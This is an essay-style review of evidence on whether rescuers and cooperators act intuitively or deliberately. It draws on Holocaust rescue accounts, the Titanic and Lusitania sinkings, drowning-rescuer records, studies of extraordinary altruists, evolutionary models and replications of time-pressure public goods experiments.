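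Jonas Paulavičius, a carpenter near Kaunas in Lithuania, at first meant to save one Jewish child but ended up hiding twelve people. He dug underground shelters by the river beside his house and tipped the soil into the water at night so that nobody would notice it. When he realised he had room for more people, he stood at road junctions looking for Jews on the run. Whatever he was thinking when he took in the first child, his later decisions involved planning, and he changed his methods as he saw what more he could do.

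Some rescuers and scholars deny that there was a decision at all. Magda Trocmé, who helped to hide Jews in the French village of Le Chambon, said "We had no time to think" and "There was no decision to make", in an account reproduced by the educational charity Facing History and Ourselves. But she immediately gave something like an argument. She asked whether we are all brothers and whether it is unjust to turn in the Jews, and concluded, "Then let us try to help!" She may have settled these questions long before any refugees arrived. Monroe (2012) interviewed five rescuers for *Hand of Compassion* and similarly argues that how they saw themselves in relation to other people made their acts spontaneous and left them no choice.

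Rescuers may also have needed to believe that they could succeed. In Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self*, the psychologist Eva Fogelman cites a colleague, Elizabeth Midlarsky, who thinks that people take responsibility for helping only if they feel able to achieve the outcome they want. If Midlarsky is right, even a very quick decision to help depended on what the rescuer expected to achieve, as we would expect of someone pursuing a goal. Fogelman finds support for Midlarsky's view in the Oliners' data, but the Oliners questioned people decades after the war, and having kept a family alive for two years would give almost anyone more faith in their ability to influence events.

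### Two cases of considered risk

None of these groups contains many people who deliberately offered their lives for someone else's. The best-known recent example of someone who did is Arnaud Beltrame, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel in the French gendarmerie. On 23 March 2018 Redouane Lakdim, who had already killed a man that morning, shot two people dead in a supermarket in Trèbes, in southern France, and held a female employee hostage. Beltrame offered to take her place. Lakdim accepted, and she escaped. Beltrame left his phone on so that the police outside could listen. About three hours later Lakdim wounded him, and police stormed the shop and killed Lakdim. Beltrame died of his wounds that night.

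An exchange of hostages is almost by definition a means to an end. Beltrame had to propose it and get the gunman, Lakdim, to agree, and he would have had no reason to do so if Lakdim had simply let the woman go. By leaving the phone on, Beltrame was also preparing for what might come next. He had practised for this kind of attack in an exercise at a local supermarket the previous December, which may have kept him calm. But he had presumably never traded places with a hostage before, so it is hard to see how the offer could have been a habit.

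Beltrame did not live to explain his decision, so it is uncertain whether he made it slowly or expected to die. An experienced officer could have thought of the exchange in seconds, though people tend to call it considered because it was so clearly purposeful. He had every reason to think that Lakdim would kill again, which makes this a much stronger case of self-sacrifice than most rescues, but he may have hoped to talk Lakdim round or overpower him.

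In 2026, 13-year-old Austin Appelbee and his family were swept out to sea off Western Australia. He swam four kilometres to get help without knowing whether his mother and siblings were still alive, and partway through he took off his life jacket because it was slowing him down. He later said, "I don't think it was me who did it", and credited God, which does little to show whether he decided intuitively or deliberately. The Catholic news site Aleteia quotes him in *Science shows why some people risk their lives for others* and presents the swim as the act of "a heart already trained to respond".

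That may be true of his setting off, but it fits his giving up the life jacket less well. Appelbee gave up his main protection against drowning for a better chance of reaching the shore in time, which meant weighing risks against benefits, even if he did so quickly and while exhausted. He was also in danger himself, so unlike Beltrame he was not choosing between safety and rescue. His words are still a useful warning that a person can carry on a difficult, flexible effort for hours and afterwards feel that he was not the one who did it.

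### Three patterns and the people missing from them

These accounts and the medallists' statements fall into three rough patterns. Some people decide quickly because they have no time, some decide quickly even though they have plenty, and some think it over first.

| Pattern | How often researchers have documented it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick, with no time to spare** | At most 15 of the 51 Carnegie rescues, if this means less than a minute by readers' estimates | People who froze or ran, and rescuers who died |
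| **Quick, with ample time** | 1,032 of 1,234 German kidney donors. More than 70 percent of the Oliners' rescuers also decided within minutes, but many had to answer on the spot | People who said yes at once and later withdrew, and people who said no at once |
| **Reached by weighing** | At most 202 of the 1,234 donors. Four of 51 medallists' statements rated at the midpoint or on the deliberative side. Some of the 26 people whom Stephens and colleagues interviewed | People who weighed the risk and decided against it |

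The numbers are not comparable across rows because the questions and the dangers differed. A donor who "had to think about it first" may not have compared any options, and one who "knew immediately" faced a risk of death that a firefighter might consider very small. Even so, the most reliable figures are for people who had time to deliberate but say they decided without deliberating. The Carnegie rescues showed a similar pattern, but that finding relies on readers' guesses about how much time the rescuers had.

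These studies can't show whether quick decisions to help usually last, because people who changed their minds were unlikely to be included. The German donors all went on to have the operation. The Oliners' rescuers had helped for long enough that Yad Vashem could confirm what they did, which usually required a survivor's testimony. Someone who took in a family on impulse and put them out the next morning would be unlikely to appear in the Oliners' study.

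*Unhinged or Unselfish* (Verbesey, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives some idea of how many would-be donors such samples can miss. Of 1,290 people who had come forward as possible donors at an American transplant centre, 119 had donated by the time of the review. Many of the others were probably unsuitable or still waiting, but some had opted out. A focus on the patient's need was the only motive that predicted donation. People who wrote things like "My brother needs this" were more likely to donate than those who wrote about what they wanted, even when the researchers allowed for how closely donor and patient were related.

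Potential donors who deliberate may be more likely to drop out, since Dew and colleagues link deliberation to ambivalence, and transplant teams commonly postpone or refuse an operation when a donor seems very ambivalent. If deliberators do drop out more often, the 16 percent of German donors who had to think first underestimates the share of people who do so when a relative needs a kidney. The figure also doesn't show whether thinking put off those who dropped out, or whether they thought for longer because they already had doubts.

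## What disaster records and measurements of rescuers show

Passenger lists, coroners' files and personality tests do not depend on what rescuers say about their own thinking. Some also cover people who could not be interviewed, such as rescuers who died. But these sources rarely show what people intended, so researchers have to infer it from who lived, who died and who helped.

### The Titanic, the Lusitania and sixteen other ships

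The Titanic took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in April 1912. The Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in May 1915, took 18 minutes. The disasters looked fairly similar in other ways. Each ship carried about 2,000 people, between 30 and 40 percent of them survived, and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, both captains ordered the crew to put women and children into the boats first. In 2010 the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler compared the two ships to find out whether people behave more selfishly when they have less time.

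Kluger explains the researchers' method in *Titanic vs. Lusitania*, an article for TIME. They used third-class passengers aged 35 or over who were travelling without children as a baseline, because these people seemed the most likely to die. They then calculated how much better or worse everyone else's chances of survival were. The table gives some of the differences in percentage points.

| | Titanic | Lusitania |
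|---|---|---|
| Children under 16 | +31 | −0.7 |
| Women aged 16 to 35 | +48.3 | +10.4 |
| Men aged 16 to 35 | −6.5 | +7.9 |
| First-class passengers | +43.9 | −11.5 |

On the Titanic, women and children were far more likely to survive than the baseline group and young men were slightly less likely to, as we would expect if men stood back from the boats. On the Lusitania, children were no more likely to survive than the baseline group, and young men were more likely to. Frey, Savage and Torgler concluded that on the Lusitania "the short-run flight impulse dominated behavior", while people on the Titanic had time to return to social norms. They also suggested a biological reason, that danger sets off a surge of adrenaline lasting a few minutes and the higher functions of the brain begin to override instinct only after it has passed.

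People's first impulse in a disaster may be to save themselves, and they may become more willing to give way to others when they have more time. Rand and Epstein expected the opposite.

However, the ships differed in more than how fast they sank. Kluger points out that the Lusitania's passengers were travelling in wartime, knew what had happened to the Titanic, and felt a sudden explosion, whereas the Titanic's passengers had felt a slow grinding. The Lusitania also listed, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the crew could not launch all the lifeboats. Live Science's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* adds that survival on the Lusitania depended more on being able to stay in a boat or tread water, so young adults would have been more likely to survive than small children and older passengers even if everyone had behaved generously.

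People on the Titanic had time to reflect, but officers also had time to pass on information, organise the loading of the boats and enforce the captain's order. Some officers reportedly shot at men who disobeyed. If a man kept away from a lifeboat because he feared being shot, we can infer little from that about what he would have chosen after thinking it over.

Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, tested the idea on 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people aboard. They left the Titanic and the Lusitania out of their main analysis because the idea had come from those two ships. On the other 16, 17.9 percent of the women survived, compared with 34.6 percent of the men. Crew members, whose duty was to get the passengers off, were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, and only 9 of 16 captains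 went down with their ships. Women had a clear survival advantage on only two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead, and a clear disadvantage on 11.

To test the effect of haste, Elinder and Erixson classed a sinking as quick if it took less than a set time. Large ships take longer to empty, so they set the limit in proportion to the number of people aboard, at 30 minutes for an average ship carrying 686. The limit was roughly 97 minutes for the Titanic, which had about 2,200 aboard and took longer than that to sink, and about 86 minutes for the Lusitania, which sank within it. Seven of the 18 ships, including the Lusitania, counted as quick.

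The shipwreck data don't show that women fared worse, relative to men, on ships that sank quickly, as we would expect if haste made men selfish. Women's relative survival on those ships was half a percentage point higher in the main sample (p = 0.81) and about three points higher after adjusting for the other factors that Elinder and Erixson studied (p = 0.45), but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The ferry Estonia, which sank in the Baltic in 1994, is classed as a slow sinking, yet 5.4 percent of the women aboard survived, compared with 22 percent of the men.

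The captain's orders may have mattered more than the time available. In the fullest analysis, an order to save women and children first improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points (p = 0.02). In a simpler analysis, the improvement was only 1.9 points and could easily be due to chance. Only three of the 16 captains gave the order, so a single ship could change the result substantially. The captain of the Arctic, which sank slowly off Canada in 1854, was one of the three, but every woman and child aboard died.

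The Birkenhead is an exception, because it sank quickly and the women still survived. Most of the men aboard the troopship were soldiers, and their officers told them to stay where they were because a rush for the boats would have swamped the one carrying the women and children. The survival figures can't show whether the soldiers obeyed because of their training or because they understood the reason for the order.

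So the records do not support the general claim that people are selfish when rushed and considerate when they have time. Time may well have mattered on the Titanic, where it let the officers enforce an order, but women have usually fared badly in slow sinkings too. The records do not support the opposite claim either, because men on ships that sank quickly were not noticeably more generous.

Women's survival is a rough measure of how much people helped. On a tilting ship with crowded stairs, stronger passengers have an advantage even if most of them are trying to help. Elinder and Erixson accept that a small gap between men's and women's survival would be ambiguous, and they base their conclusion, "every man for himself", on the size of the gap. But they also found that passengers travelling in a group were less likely to survive than others. This could be because people went back for their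 relatives, or because groups move more slowly. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a 2026 study of an evacuation drill, describes the idea that panic and selfishness take over in disasters as a persistent misconception. Men on these ships could have ignored the rule about women and children and still done a lot to help the people they were travelling with.

### Help within fifteen seconds

Even a quick shipwreck lasts for minutes, whereas a bystander who sees someone collapse may respond in seconds. In the 1960s and 1970s psychologists staged many such emergencies and timed how quickly bystanders responded. Jane Piliavin, who ran some of these experiments, thought that people normally weigh the drawbacks of helping against those of not helping. But she and her colleagues predicted "rapid, impulsive, noncalculative irrational helping or escape behavior" in special circumstances and from certain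 kinds of people.

Staub (2003), in *Spontaneous (or Impulsive) Helping*, gives the criteria Piliavin used in 1976 to identify studies of impulsive helping. A study qualified if, in at least one experimental condition, bystanders helped within 15 seconds on average or at least 85 percent of them helped. She found that impulsive helping was associated with a combination of four circumstances. The bystander could see the victim or hear clear cries for help, did not suspect an experiment, was already standing or moving, and had met the victim before. Impulsive helping was also more likely when the emergency began suddenly and seemed to leave little time.

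None of this directly shows that bystanders acted without deliberating. The 85 percent criterion would include an emergency in which nearly everyone helped after a minute's thought. Most of the conditions also make helping easier for someone who deliberates. A bystander who can see what is wrong has less to work out, and one who is already on her feet can get there sooner.

In a 1969 experiment, Irving Piliavin, Judith Rodin and Jane Piliavin had men pretend to collapse in New York subway carriages. When the man carried a cane, passengers helped him without prompting in 62 of 65 trials, usually within seconds. When he smelled of alcohol and carried a bottle, they helped without prompting in 19 of 38. The fall was much the same, so passengers must have noticed what kind of trouble the man seemed to be in before they got up. This doesn't prove that they were pursuing a goal, because a habit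 can also depend on cues such as a cane.

Staub's example of impulsive helping is better evidence of a goal. A passer-by saw a boy falling from a sixth-floor window, ran over and caught him. The passer-by cannot have had time to compare options, but he had to judge where the boy would land and get there in time. He could hardly have practised this. He also put himself in danger, unlike the subway passengers, who risked little more than embarrassment.

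Piliavin and her colleagues expected people to flee on impulse as well as help on impulse. If they are right, acting on impulse does not in itself make someone more likely to help, and something else must explain why one person runs towards the danger and another runs away.

Recordings of street conflicts suggest that bystanders don't usually run away, at least when the danger is moderate. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, a textbook chapter, describes research by Marie Lindegaard's team in three countries, including South Africa, where stepping into a dispute can be dangerous. Bystanders intervened in almost every case, and intervention was more likely when more of them were present. But intervening could mean as little as a calming gesture, and a person who puts a hand on someone's shoulder can easily step back if someone pulls a knife.

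### Would-be rescuers who drown

If some rescuers act without weighing the danger, we would expect some of them to die in attempts they would not have made after a moment's thought. Drownings are the best cases to examine, because public health researchers count the rescuers who die and record some of the circumstances.

*Dying to help* (Lawes, Rijksen and colleagues, 2020) identified 67 bystanders who died while attempting rescues on the Australian coast between July 2004 and June 2019, all but two of them by drowning. Rip currents, which carry swimmers out to sea, were present in 73 percent of the cases where this was known, and 97 percent of the rescuers had taken nothing that floats. Lawes and colleagues cite "impulsive and emotive reactions" and a lack of the skills needed to judge the danger among the reasons rescuers drown.

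Lawes and colleagues had data only on deaths, so the 97 percent is weak evidence that these people ran straight in. They compared it with an arbitrary 50 percent, when the comparison needed is the share of successful rescuers who went without a float. Since floats save lives, rescuers who used one would be rare among the dead even if they were common among rescuers overall. Some of the 67 may also have looked for a float and found nothing suitable.

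A rescuer can also drown after thinking carefully if she is wrong about the water. More than half of the dead were visitors to the area, and someone who does not recognise a rip current may reasonably conclude that she can swim 30 metres and back. Of the dead, 69 percent were trying to save a relative and only 9 percent a stranger, and in 64 percent of cases the person in trouble was under 18. Many parents would accept a high risk of drowning for a fair chance of saving their child, however long they had to decide.

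Işın, Turgut and Peden (2021), in *Descriptive Epidemiology of Rescue-Related Fatal Drowning in Turkey*, used news reports to identify 237 bystanders who drowned during rescue attempts between 2015 and 2019. Thirty-four were between 5 and 14 years old. The person they tried to save survived in 77 cases, about a third, and 108 of the 237 died in incidents that killed more than one rescuer.

Those multiple deaths are the strongest sign in these records that people sometimes persist with one rescue method when they should try another. Some of the rescuers probably went in together. But anyone who swam out after watching the first rescuer go under had just seen that method fail. We would expect someone pursuing a goal to look for a rope or a branch instead, but there may have been no rope, and there were now two people to save.

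Only a small minority of rescue attempts kill the rescuer. *Mortality among drowning rescuers in China, 2013* points out that studies of this kind count the rescuers who died but have no count of those who tried and lived. Lawes and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 23 percent of respondents had at some time performed a water rescue, while about five people a year drowned attempting one nationwide. *Characteristics of aquatic rescues undertaken by bystanders in Australia* notes that most bystanders have no training in water rescue but often save lives. In Australia, the victim usually survived even when the rescuer drowned. The Chinese study quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent, though some of those victims might have survived anyway.

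Rescuers who go straight into the water usually survive, and they often save the victim. These records are good evidence that people misjudge the danger of water, but weaker evidence that they fail to weigh the risk at all. Işın and colleagues recommend teaching people to reach for the victim or throw something before they think of swimming. This advice assumes that training can change what a bystander does first, and it would be useful whether bystanders now swim out of habit or because they choose a method too hastily.

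### Size and training

Drowning records describe only people who tried to help, but *Bystander Intervention into Crime* (Huston, Ruggiero and colleagues, 1981) included a comparison group. The researchers interviewed 32 people who had stepped in during dangerous crimes, such as muggings and armed robberies, and compared them with people of similar age, sex, education and ethnic background who had not intervened in a crime. The interveners were taller and heavier. They had more training in life-saving, medical care and police work, and more of them described themselves as strong, aggressive, emotional and principled. The researchers concluded that a sense of being capable had motivated the interveners more than humanitarian concern had.

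The training could fit either account of rescue. A man with police training may have practiced a response until it became automatic, but he also has good reason to believe that he can stop the attacker. Height and weight are more informative, because being large does not in itself train a response. Large people may have been more willing to act because they were more likely to succeed and less likely to get hurt, as we would expect if their decisions depended on what the act could achieve. They may also have formed a habit of intervening because confrontations had tended to go their way, but that habit would still have come from beliefs or experiences about outcomes.

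The study included only 32 interveners, and the interviews took place after the event. A man may describe himself as strong and aggressive partly because he has tackled a robber, though this bias would not affect the data on height.

### Carnegie rescuers and the value of other people

A goal-directed decision depends on how much the person cares about the outcome, as well as on their capability. Shawn Rhoads, Abigail Marsh and colleagues measured something close to this concern in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* (2023), which compared 347 people who had done something exceptionally altruistic with 207 who had not. Of the altruists, 27 were Carnegie medallists and the rest were organ or marrow donors or humanitarian aid workers.

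All of them filled in a personality questionnaire with a scale for honesty-humility, which measures how far people avoid gaining at others' expense. Low scorers tend to be greedier, more manipulative and more likely to cheat. The Carnegie rescuers scored higher than the comparison group, as did every other group except the liver donors, of whom there were only 12. The rescuers also scored lower on personal distress, a measure of how upset people get on their own account in an emergency. This may help to explain how they could act, since someone overwhelmed by her own alarm is likely to freeze or leave instead of attending to the victim.

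Rhoads and colleagues also gave 275 of the participants a test of social discounting, which means valuing a benefit less when it goes to someone more distant from you. Participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, with their nearest friend or relative at number 1 and someone they would barely recognise at number 100. They then made a series of choices between keeping a sum of money and giving it up for a person at a particular place on the list. Their choices usually follow the formula

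*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount someone would give up for the person at place *N* on the list, *V*₀ is the amount before any discounting, and *k* is how steeply their generosity falls with distance.

Suppose *V*₀ is 85 dollars and *k* is 0.06. The formula then gives 85 / 1.06, or about 80 dollars, for the person at number 1 and 85 / 7, or about 12 dollars, for the person at number 100. If *k* were 0.03, the amount for number 1 would hardly change, but the amount for number 100 would rise to 85 / 4, or about 21 dollars. These values of *k* are close to the study's estimates for the comparison group (0.06) and the Carnegie rescuers (0.03).

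The rescuers therefore seemed more generous to distant people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The table shows how each group's discounting rate differed from the comparison group's. Negative numbers mean less discounting.

| Group | People in the whole study | Difference in log *k* | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver donors | 12 | −1.93 | 0.015 |
| Kidney donors to strangers | 132 | −1.33 | 0.004 |
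| Aid workers | 53 | −1.17 | 0.015 |
| Kidney donors to a specified person | 68 | −0.97 | 0.029 |
| Carnegie rescuers | 27 | −0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marrow donors | 55 | −0.63 | 0.21 |

The rescuers' result is too imprecise to show whether they value strangers more than other people do. Their discounting rate could plausibly be anywhere from a ninth of the comparison group's rate to twice that rate. Not every participant took this test, and the number of rescuers who did was probably small. The test was the most direct measure of how much they value others, and without a clear result from it, the case that rescuers are unusually unselfish rests on their questionnaire answers.

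The study also included a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check an answer that comes quickly to mind. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents, but the answer is 5. If extraordinary altruists generally went with their first impulse, they should do badly on questions like this. Cognitive reflection distinguished at most three of the six groups from the comparison group, and the same was true of every measure of risk-taking and risk perception.

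Rhoads and colleagues then used a statistical model to select, from 25 measures, those that best separated altruists from other people. The model did not select cognitive reflection. It did select willingness to take social risks, such as openly disagreeing with a friend, but altruists scored only slightly lower on this and the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Discounting, honesty-humility and personal distress contributed most to separating the groups. However, the model pooled all the altruists, so it mostly reflects donors and aid workers, who had plenty of time to decide. A rescuer could also be careful with puzzles and still run into a burning house without deliberating, so even a clear result for the 27 medallists would have been little evidence of how they decided on the day.

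All the altruists took these tests after their good deeds, so the deeds may have changed how they answered. Rhoads and colleagues think this unlikely, because altruists who had come to see themselves as heroes should have reported unusual empathic concern, and these altruists did not. Their scores also differed from what people expect of altruists. Two samples of about 200 Americans expected such people to be more outgoing, agreeable and conscientious as well as more honest and humble. This mismatch makes it less likely that the altruists answered to fit a popular image, but a close encounter with death could still have made some of the medallists less interested in money and status.

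If the differences did come first, they fit the view that people rescue others because they care what happens to them. Rhoads and colleagues also argue that acts this rare are unlikely to be learned behaviour. Almost nobody practises pulling strangers out of burning cars, so a specific habit of doing it is hard to imagine. But the general habit of helping that David Rand, one of the paper's authors, has proposed elsewhere could still lead someone to help in an unfamiliar emergency.

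## Money games that test whether intuition favours helping

Since 2012, researchers have run dozens of experiments in which they ask people to decide how much money to share, randomly assigning some to decide at once and others to stop and think first, which they can't do with bystanders at a fire. Random assignment allows a fair comparison between people who had to hurry and similar people who had time. Interviews and disaster records don't provide this.

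### The public goods game

The usual test is the public goods game. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave each of four strangers $4 and asked them to decide privately how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally among the four, including anyone who had put in nothing. A player who contributed a dollar therefore got 50 cents back, and each of the other three gained 50 cents. The table shows a player's earnings in the simplest cases.

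| | She contributes $4 | She keeps $4 |
|---|---|---|
| The other three contribute everything | $8 | $10 |
| The other three contribute nothing | $2 | $4 |

A player earns $2 more by keeping her money, whatever the others do, but all four players earn twice as much if everyone contributes as they do if nobody does. They play only once and can't tell who else is in their group, so a generous player can't expect anyone to repay her. Psychologists call contributing "cooperation". As in a rescue, the helper gives something up so that other people can gain more than she loses.

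### The social heuristics hypothesis

The social heuristics hypothesis is meant to explain why people contribute at all. As Rand (2019) states it in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, intuition favours what usually benefits a person in the long run, while deliberation favours what benefits them in the situation at hand. Cooperation usually benefits most people because they deal with the same people again, have reputations to keep and live under institutions that reward it. Someone who decides quickly in an anonymous game should therefore tend to contribute as she would among colleagues. If she thinks it over, she should notice that nobody can repay her.

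The hypothesis is that deliberation pushes everyone towards self-interest. Hurrying a group should therefore raise its average contribution, even if some members have learned selfish intuitions because selfishness has benefited them.

Rand and Epstein treated the Carnegie medallists as the high-stakes case. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) accordingly cites both the interviews with rescuers and the money games as evidence of intuitive cooperation.

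If the hypothesis is right, a rescuer acts out of something like habit, because she responds as she would to an everyday request for help even though the usual reward, a later benefit to herself, is missing. The victim's survival matters as much as ever, so the hypothesis leaves open whether she would still run to a burning car that she could see was empty.

It is also unclear how widely such a default should apply. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) extends the hypothesis to any one-shot game by pairing each game with a real-life counterpart, which may be repeated and may have different payoffs, as long as their order is almost the same. In a rescue, as in an everyday favour, the helper gives something up and the other person gains more, so the order of payoffs is the same. But the amounts at stake in a rescue are far outside the range that most people have learned from.

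### When it pays to cooperate without thinking

Adam Bear and David Rand turned the hypothesis into a mathematical model in 2016, and *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends it. In the model, members of a large population meet in pairs. Each can cooperate, which means she gives up *c* and her partner gains *b*, or defect, which changes neither player's payoff. With probability *p* the two have a continuing relationship. Otherwise, they never meet again.

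In a one-off meeting, defecting saves *c* whatever the partner does. In a continuing relationship, two cooperators earn *b* − *c* each, but if either defects, both end up with nothing, because the exploited partner soon stops cooperating. Cooperating is then the better choice as long as the partner cooperates too.

People who act on intuition don't know which kind of meeting they are in, so they respond the same way to both. They can find out by deliberating, but this takes time and attention. The amount needed varies randomly between 0 and 1 from one meeting to the next, and if it exceeds a person's limit, *T*, she goes with her intuition.

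Take someone whose intuition is to cooperate. Deliberating changes what she does only if the meeting turns out to be one-off, in which case she defects and saves *c*. The chance of this is 1 − *p*, so the most she should pay to deliberate is

*T* = *c*(1 − *p*)

Her intuition must also be better than the opposite one. Suppose that her partner follows the same strategy and that deliberating is too expensive this time. If she cooperates blindly, she gains *b* − *c* in continuing relationships and loses *c* in one-off meetings. This pays when *p*(*b* − *c*) is greater than *c*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to

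*p* > *c*/*b*

If cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 4, more than a quarter of meetings must be with people she will deal with again.

Bear and colleagues call this strategy the dual-process cooperator. Its rival is the intuitive defector, who never cooperates and never deliberates. A population of intuitive defectors is stable whatever the value of *p*, because a lone cooperator among them gains nothing. To find out which strategy evolution would favour, Bear and colleagues compare how well each does when half the population follows one and half the other. With deliberation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the dual-process cooperator does better when

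*p*(*b* − *c*) − 2*T* + *T*² > 0

The first term is what cooperators earn from one another in continuing relationships. The second is what they would lose in one-off meetings if they never deliberated, and the third is the net amount that deliberating saves them. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, the total is positive when *p* is above about 0.3.

Just above that point, *T* is 0.7, so a dual-process cooperator deliberates in 70 percent of her meetings and cooperates in only 30 percent of the one-off ones. If nine meetings in ten are with people she will see again, *T* falls to 0.1. She then deliberates in only 10 percent of her meetings and cooperates in 90 percent of the one-off ones, although she never gains by cooperating in those.

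### Why deliberation never adds cooperation in the model

If someone already cooperates by intuition, deliberation can only make her cooperate less. It could increase cooperation only in people who defect by intuition but switch to cooperating when they discover that a relationship will continue. Such a person gains from switching only if her partner has also deliberated, because otherwise the partner defects. When the costs of deliberating are spread evenly, the partner deliberates with probability *T*, so deliberating is worth *p*(*b* − *c*)*T*.

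Suppose that *p* is 0.2, with *b* and *c* as before. Deliberating is then worth 0.6*T*, which is less than *T*. If everyone is willing to pay 0.5, deliberating is worth only 0.3. If they all lower their limits to 0.3, it is worth 0.18, and so on until nobody deliberates and everyone defects. A value of *p* above one third would stop this decline, but blind cooperation would then also be profitable, and people would do better with cooperative intuitions.

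This result depends on the assumption that all costs of deliberation are equally likely. Jagau and van Veelen (2016), in *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, replaced it with hump-shaped distributions, in which most costs lie near a typical value, and found that evolution could then favour people who defect by intuition and cooperate after deliberating. In an invented example, deliberating nearly always costs about 0.2 and everyone is willing to pay that. A partner has then almost certainly deliberated too, so deliberating is worth about 0.6, well above its cost, while cooperating without deliberating still loses money on average. The published version, *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017), calls the original assumption "seemingly innocuous".

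In Mosleh and Rand's simulations, people copied successful neighbours, and intuitive cooperation spread more easily when each person had fewer neighbours. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini, 2023), each person instead repeated whatever had earned her the most, which is closer to how people acquire their intuitions according to the hypothesis. There was a similar switch from defection to intuitive cooperation as *p* rose, but having fewer neighbours now made cooperation harder, and people were willing to give up about twice as much of their payoff to deliberate. So the switch is fairly robust, but how much people deliberate depends heavily on how they learn.

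### Altruists and mortal danger in the model

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Kristian Myrseth and Conny Wollbrant object that the model leaves out altruism. They argue that someone who cares about her partner would want to cooperate even after deliberating and finding that the meeting was one-off. Because this costs her *c* each time, people who defect at least occasionally would do better and altruists would die out. They add that altruism is well documented in people, so we can't use a model in which it cannot survive to determine whether human cooperation is intuitive.

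The model could still be right about cooperation that comes from self-interest. But the objection matters a great deal for rescue, because in the model people deliberate only to find out what is best for themselves. A rescuer who wants the victim to live can think for a minute, understand that nobody will ever repay her, and attempt the rescue anyway.

The formulas also fit mortal danger poorly. If a rescuer is likely to die saving one person, *c* is nearly as large as *b*, and *p* would have to be close to 1 for cooperating without deliberation to be worthwhile. She should also be willing to give up a great deal to deliberate, since *T* rises with *c*. A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that people learn the default from small favours and that stopping to think in an emergency risks a great deal, because the victim may die in the meantime. That reply works only if the rescuer does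 not intuitively distinguish a fire from a small favour.

Bear and colleagues consider a similar case in their extended model, where intuition can pick up some cues about the kind of meeting. Evolution may then favour people who cooperate by intuition only when the cues suggest a continuing relationship. But when such relationships are common enough, it favours people who ignore the cues and always cooperate, because wrongly defecting forfeits *b* − *c* while wrongly cooperating loses only *c*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, those losses are 3 and 1. Ignoring the cues is much harder to justify when wrongly cooperating could be fatal.

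### Ten seconds to decide

The experimental debate began in 2012, when Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published several studies of the public goods game. In two of them, some players had to decide within ten seconds and the rest had to wait at least ten seconds. In the laboratory version, players who obeyed the time limit contributed 15.3 percentage points more of their money (about 61 cents on a $4 stake) than players who obeyed the delay.

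Only about half of the hurried players answered in time, and Rand, Greene and Nowak excluded the rest. According to Bouwmeester and colleagues, the difference in the laboratory shrank to 8.6 points when everyone was included. The difference was not statistically significant in either experiment alone, but it was when Rand, Greene and Nowak combined the two.

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, then tried several times to find the effect online and failed. Over three of these attempts, they changed the procedure step by step until it closely matched the original. With 40 cents at stake, hurried players contributed 23.1, 22.7 and 24.7 cents on average, and delayed players 23.1, 24.6 and 22.3 cents. One possible reason is that online workers had become too experienced. In a 2013 survey, the median American worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk reported playing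 ten public goods games, and Rand's own team had found that the effect faded and then disappeared among these workers. But Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also found no effect in a final experiment with inexperienced players.

Their first experiment came close to an outcome devaluation test. Some players learned that the other three members of their group were computers that contributed random amounts, so presumably no other person would gain from their generosity. These players gave just as much as those grouped with people. When players did not know the others' contributions, hurried players gave an average of 20.8 cents to a group of people and 24.1 cents to a group of computers. Delayed players gave 17.1 cents to people and 22.3 cents to computers.

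People who keep giving when nobody benefits may be acting out of habit. If so, a ten-second delay was not enough to stop them. But many of these players seem not to have understood the game. When Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester asked them to work out a simple payoff, only 10 percent answered correctly, and another 33 percent were partly correct. Some players may therefore have given because they miscalculated and thought contributing would earn them more money, rather than out of habit.

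### Twenty-one laboratories

Bouwmeester and colleagues organised a much larger test, in which 21 laboratories in 12 countries repeated the original laboratory experiment with 3,596 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance, and Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the design.

Hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than delayed players when the analysis included everyone, but 10.4 points more when it included only those who had obeyed the time rules. The results differed so much because 65.9 percent of the hurried players had missed the ten-second limit, while only 7.5 percent of the delayed players had answered too early.

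Suppose that half of all people are naturally quick and give 60 percent of their money, the other half are slow and give 40 percent, and time pressure doesn't change what anyone gives. Under time pressure, the slow half miss the limit, and if we drop them, the average contribution is 60 percent. In the delay condition, almost everyone waits, and the average is about 50 percent. The experiment then appears to show that time pressure raises contributions by 10 percentage points, but the difference comes from dropping the slow people. Earlier studies found that people who answer quickly tend to give more, so this bias is a realistic concern.

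Counting everyone avoids selection bias but can hide a real effect, because people who answered slowly may not have relied on intuition. But this dilution probably can't explain the whole result. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who answered in time, and had not changed anyone else's, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the two analyses together were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

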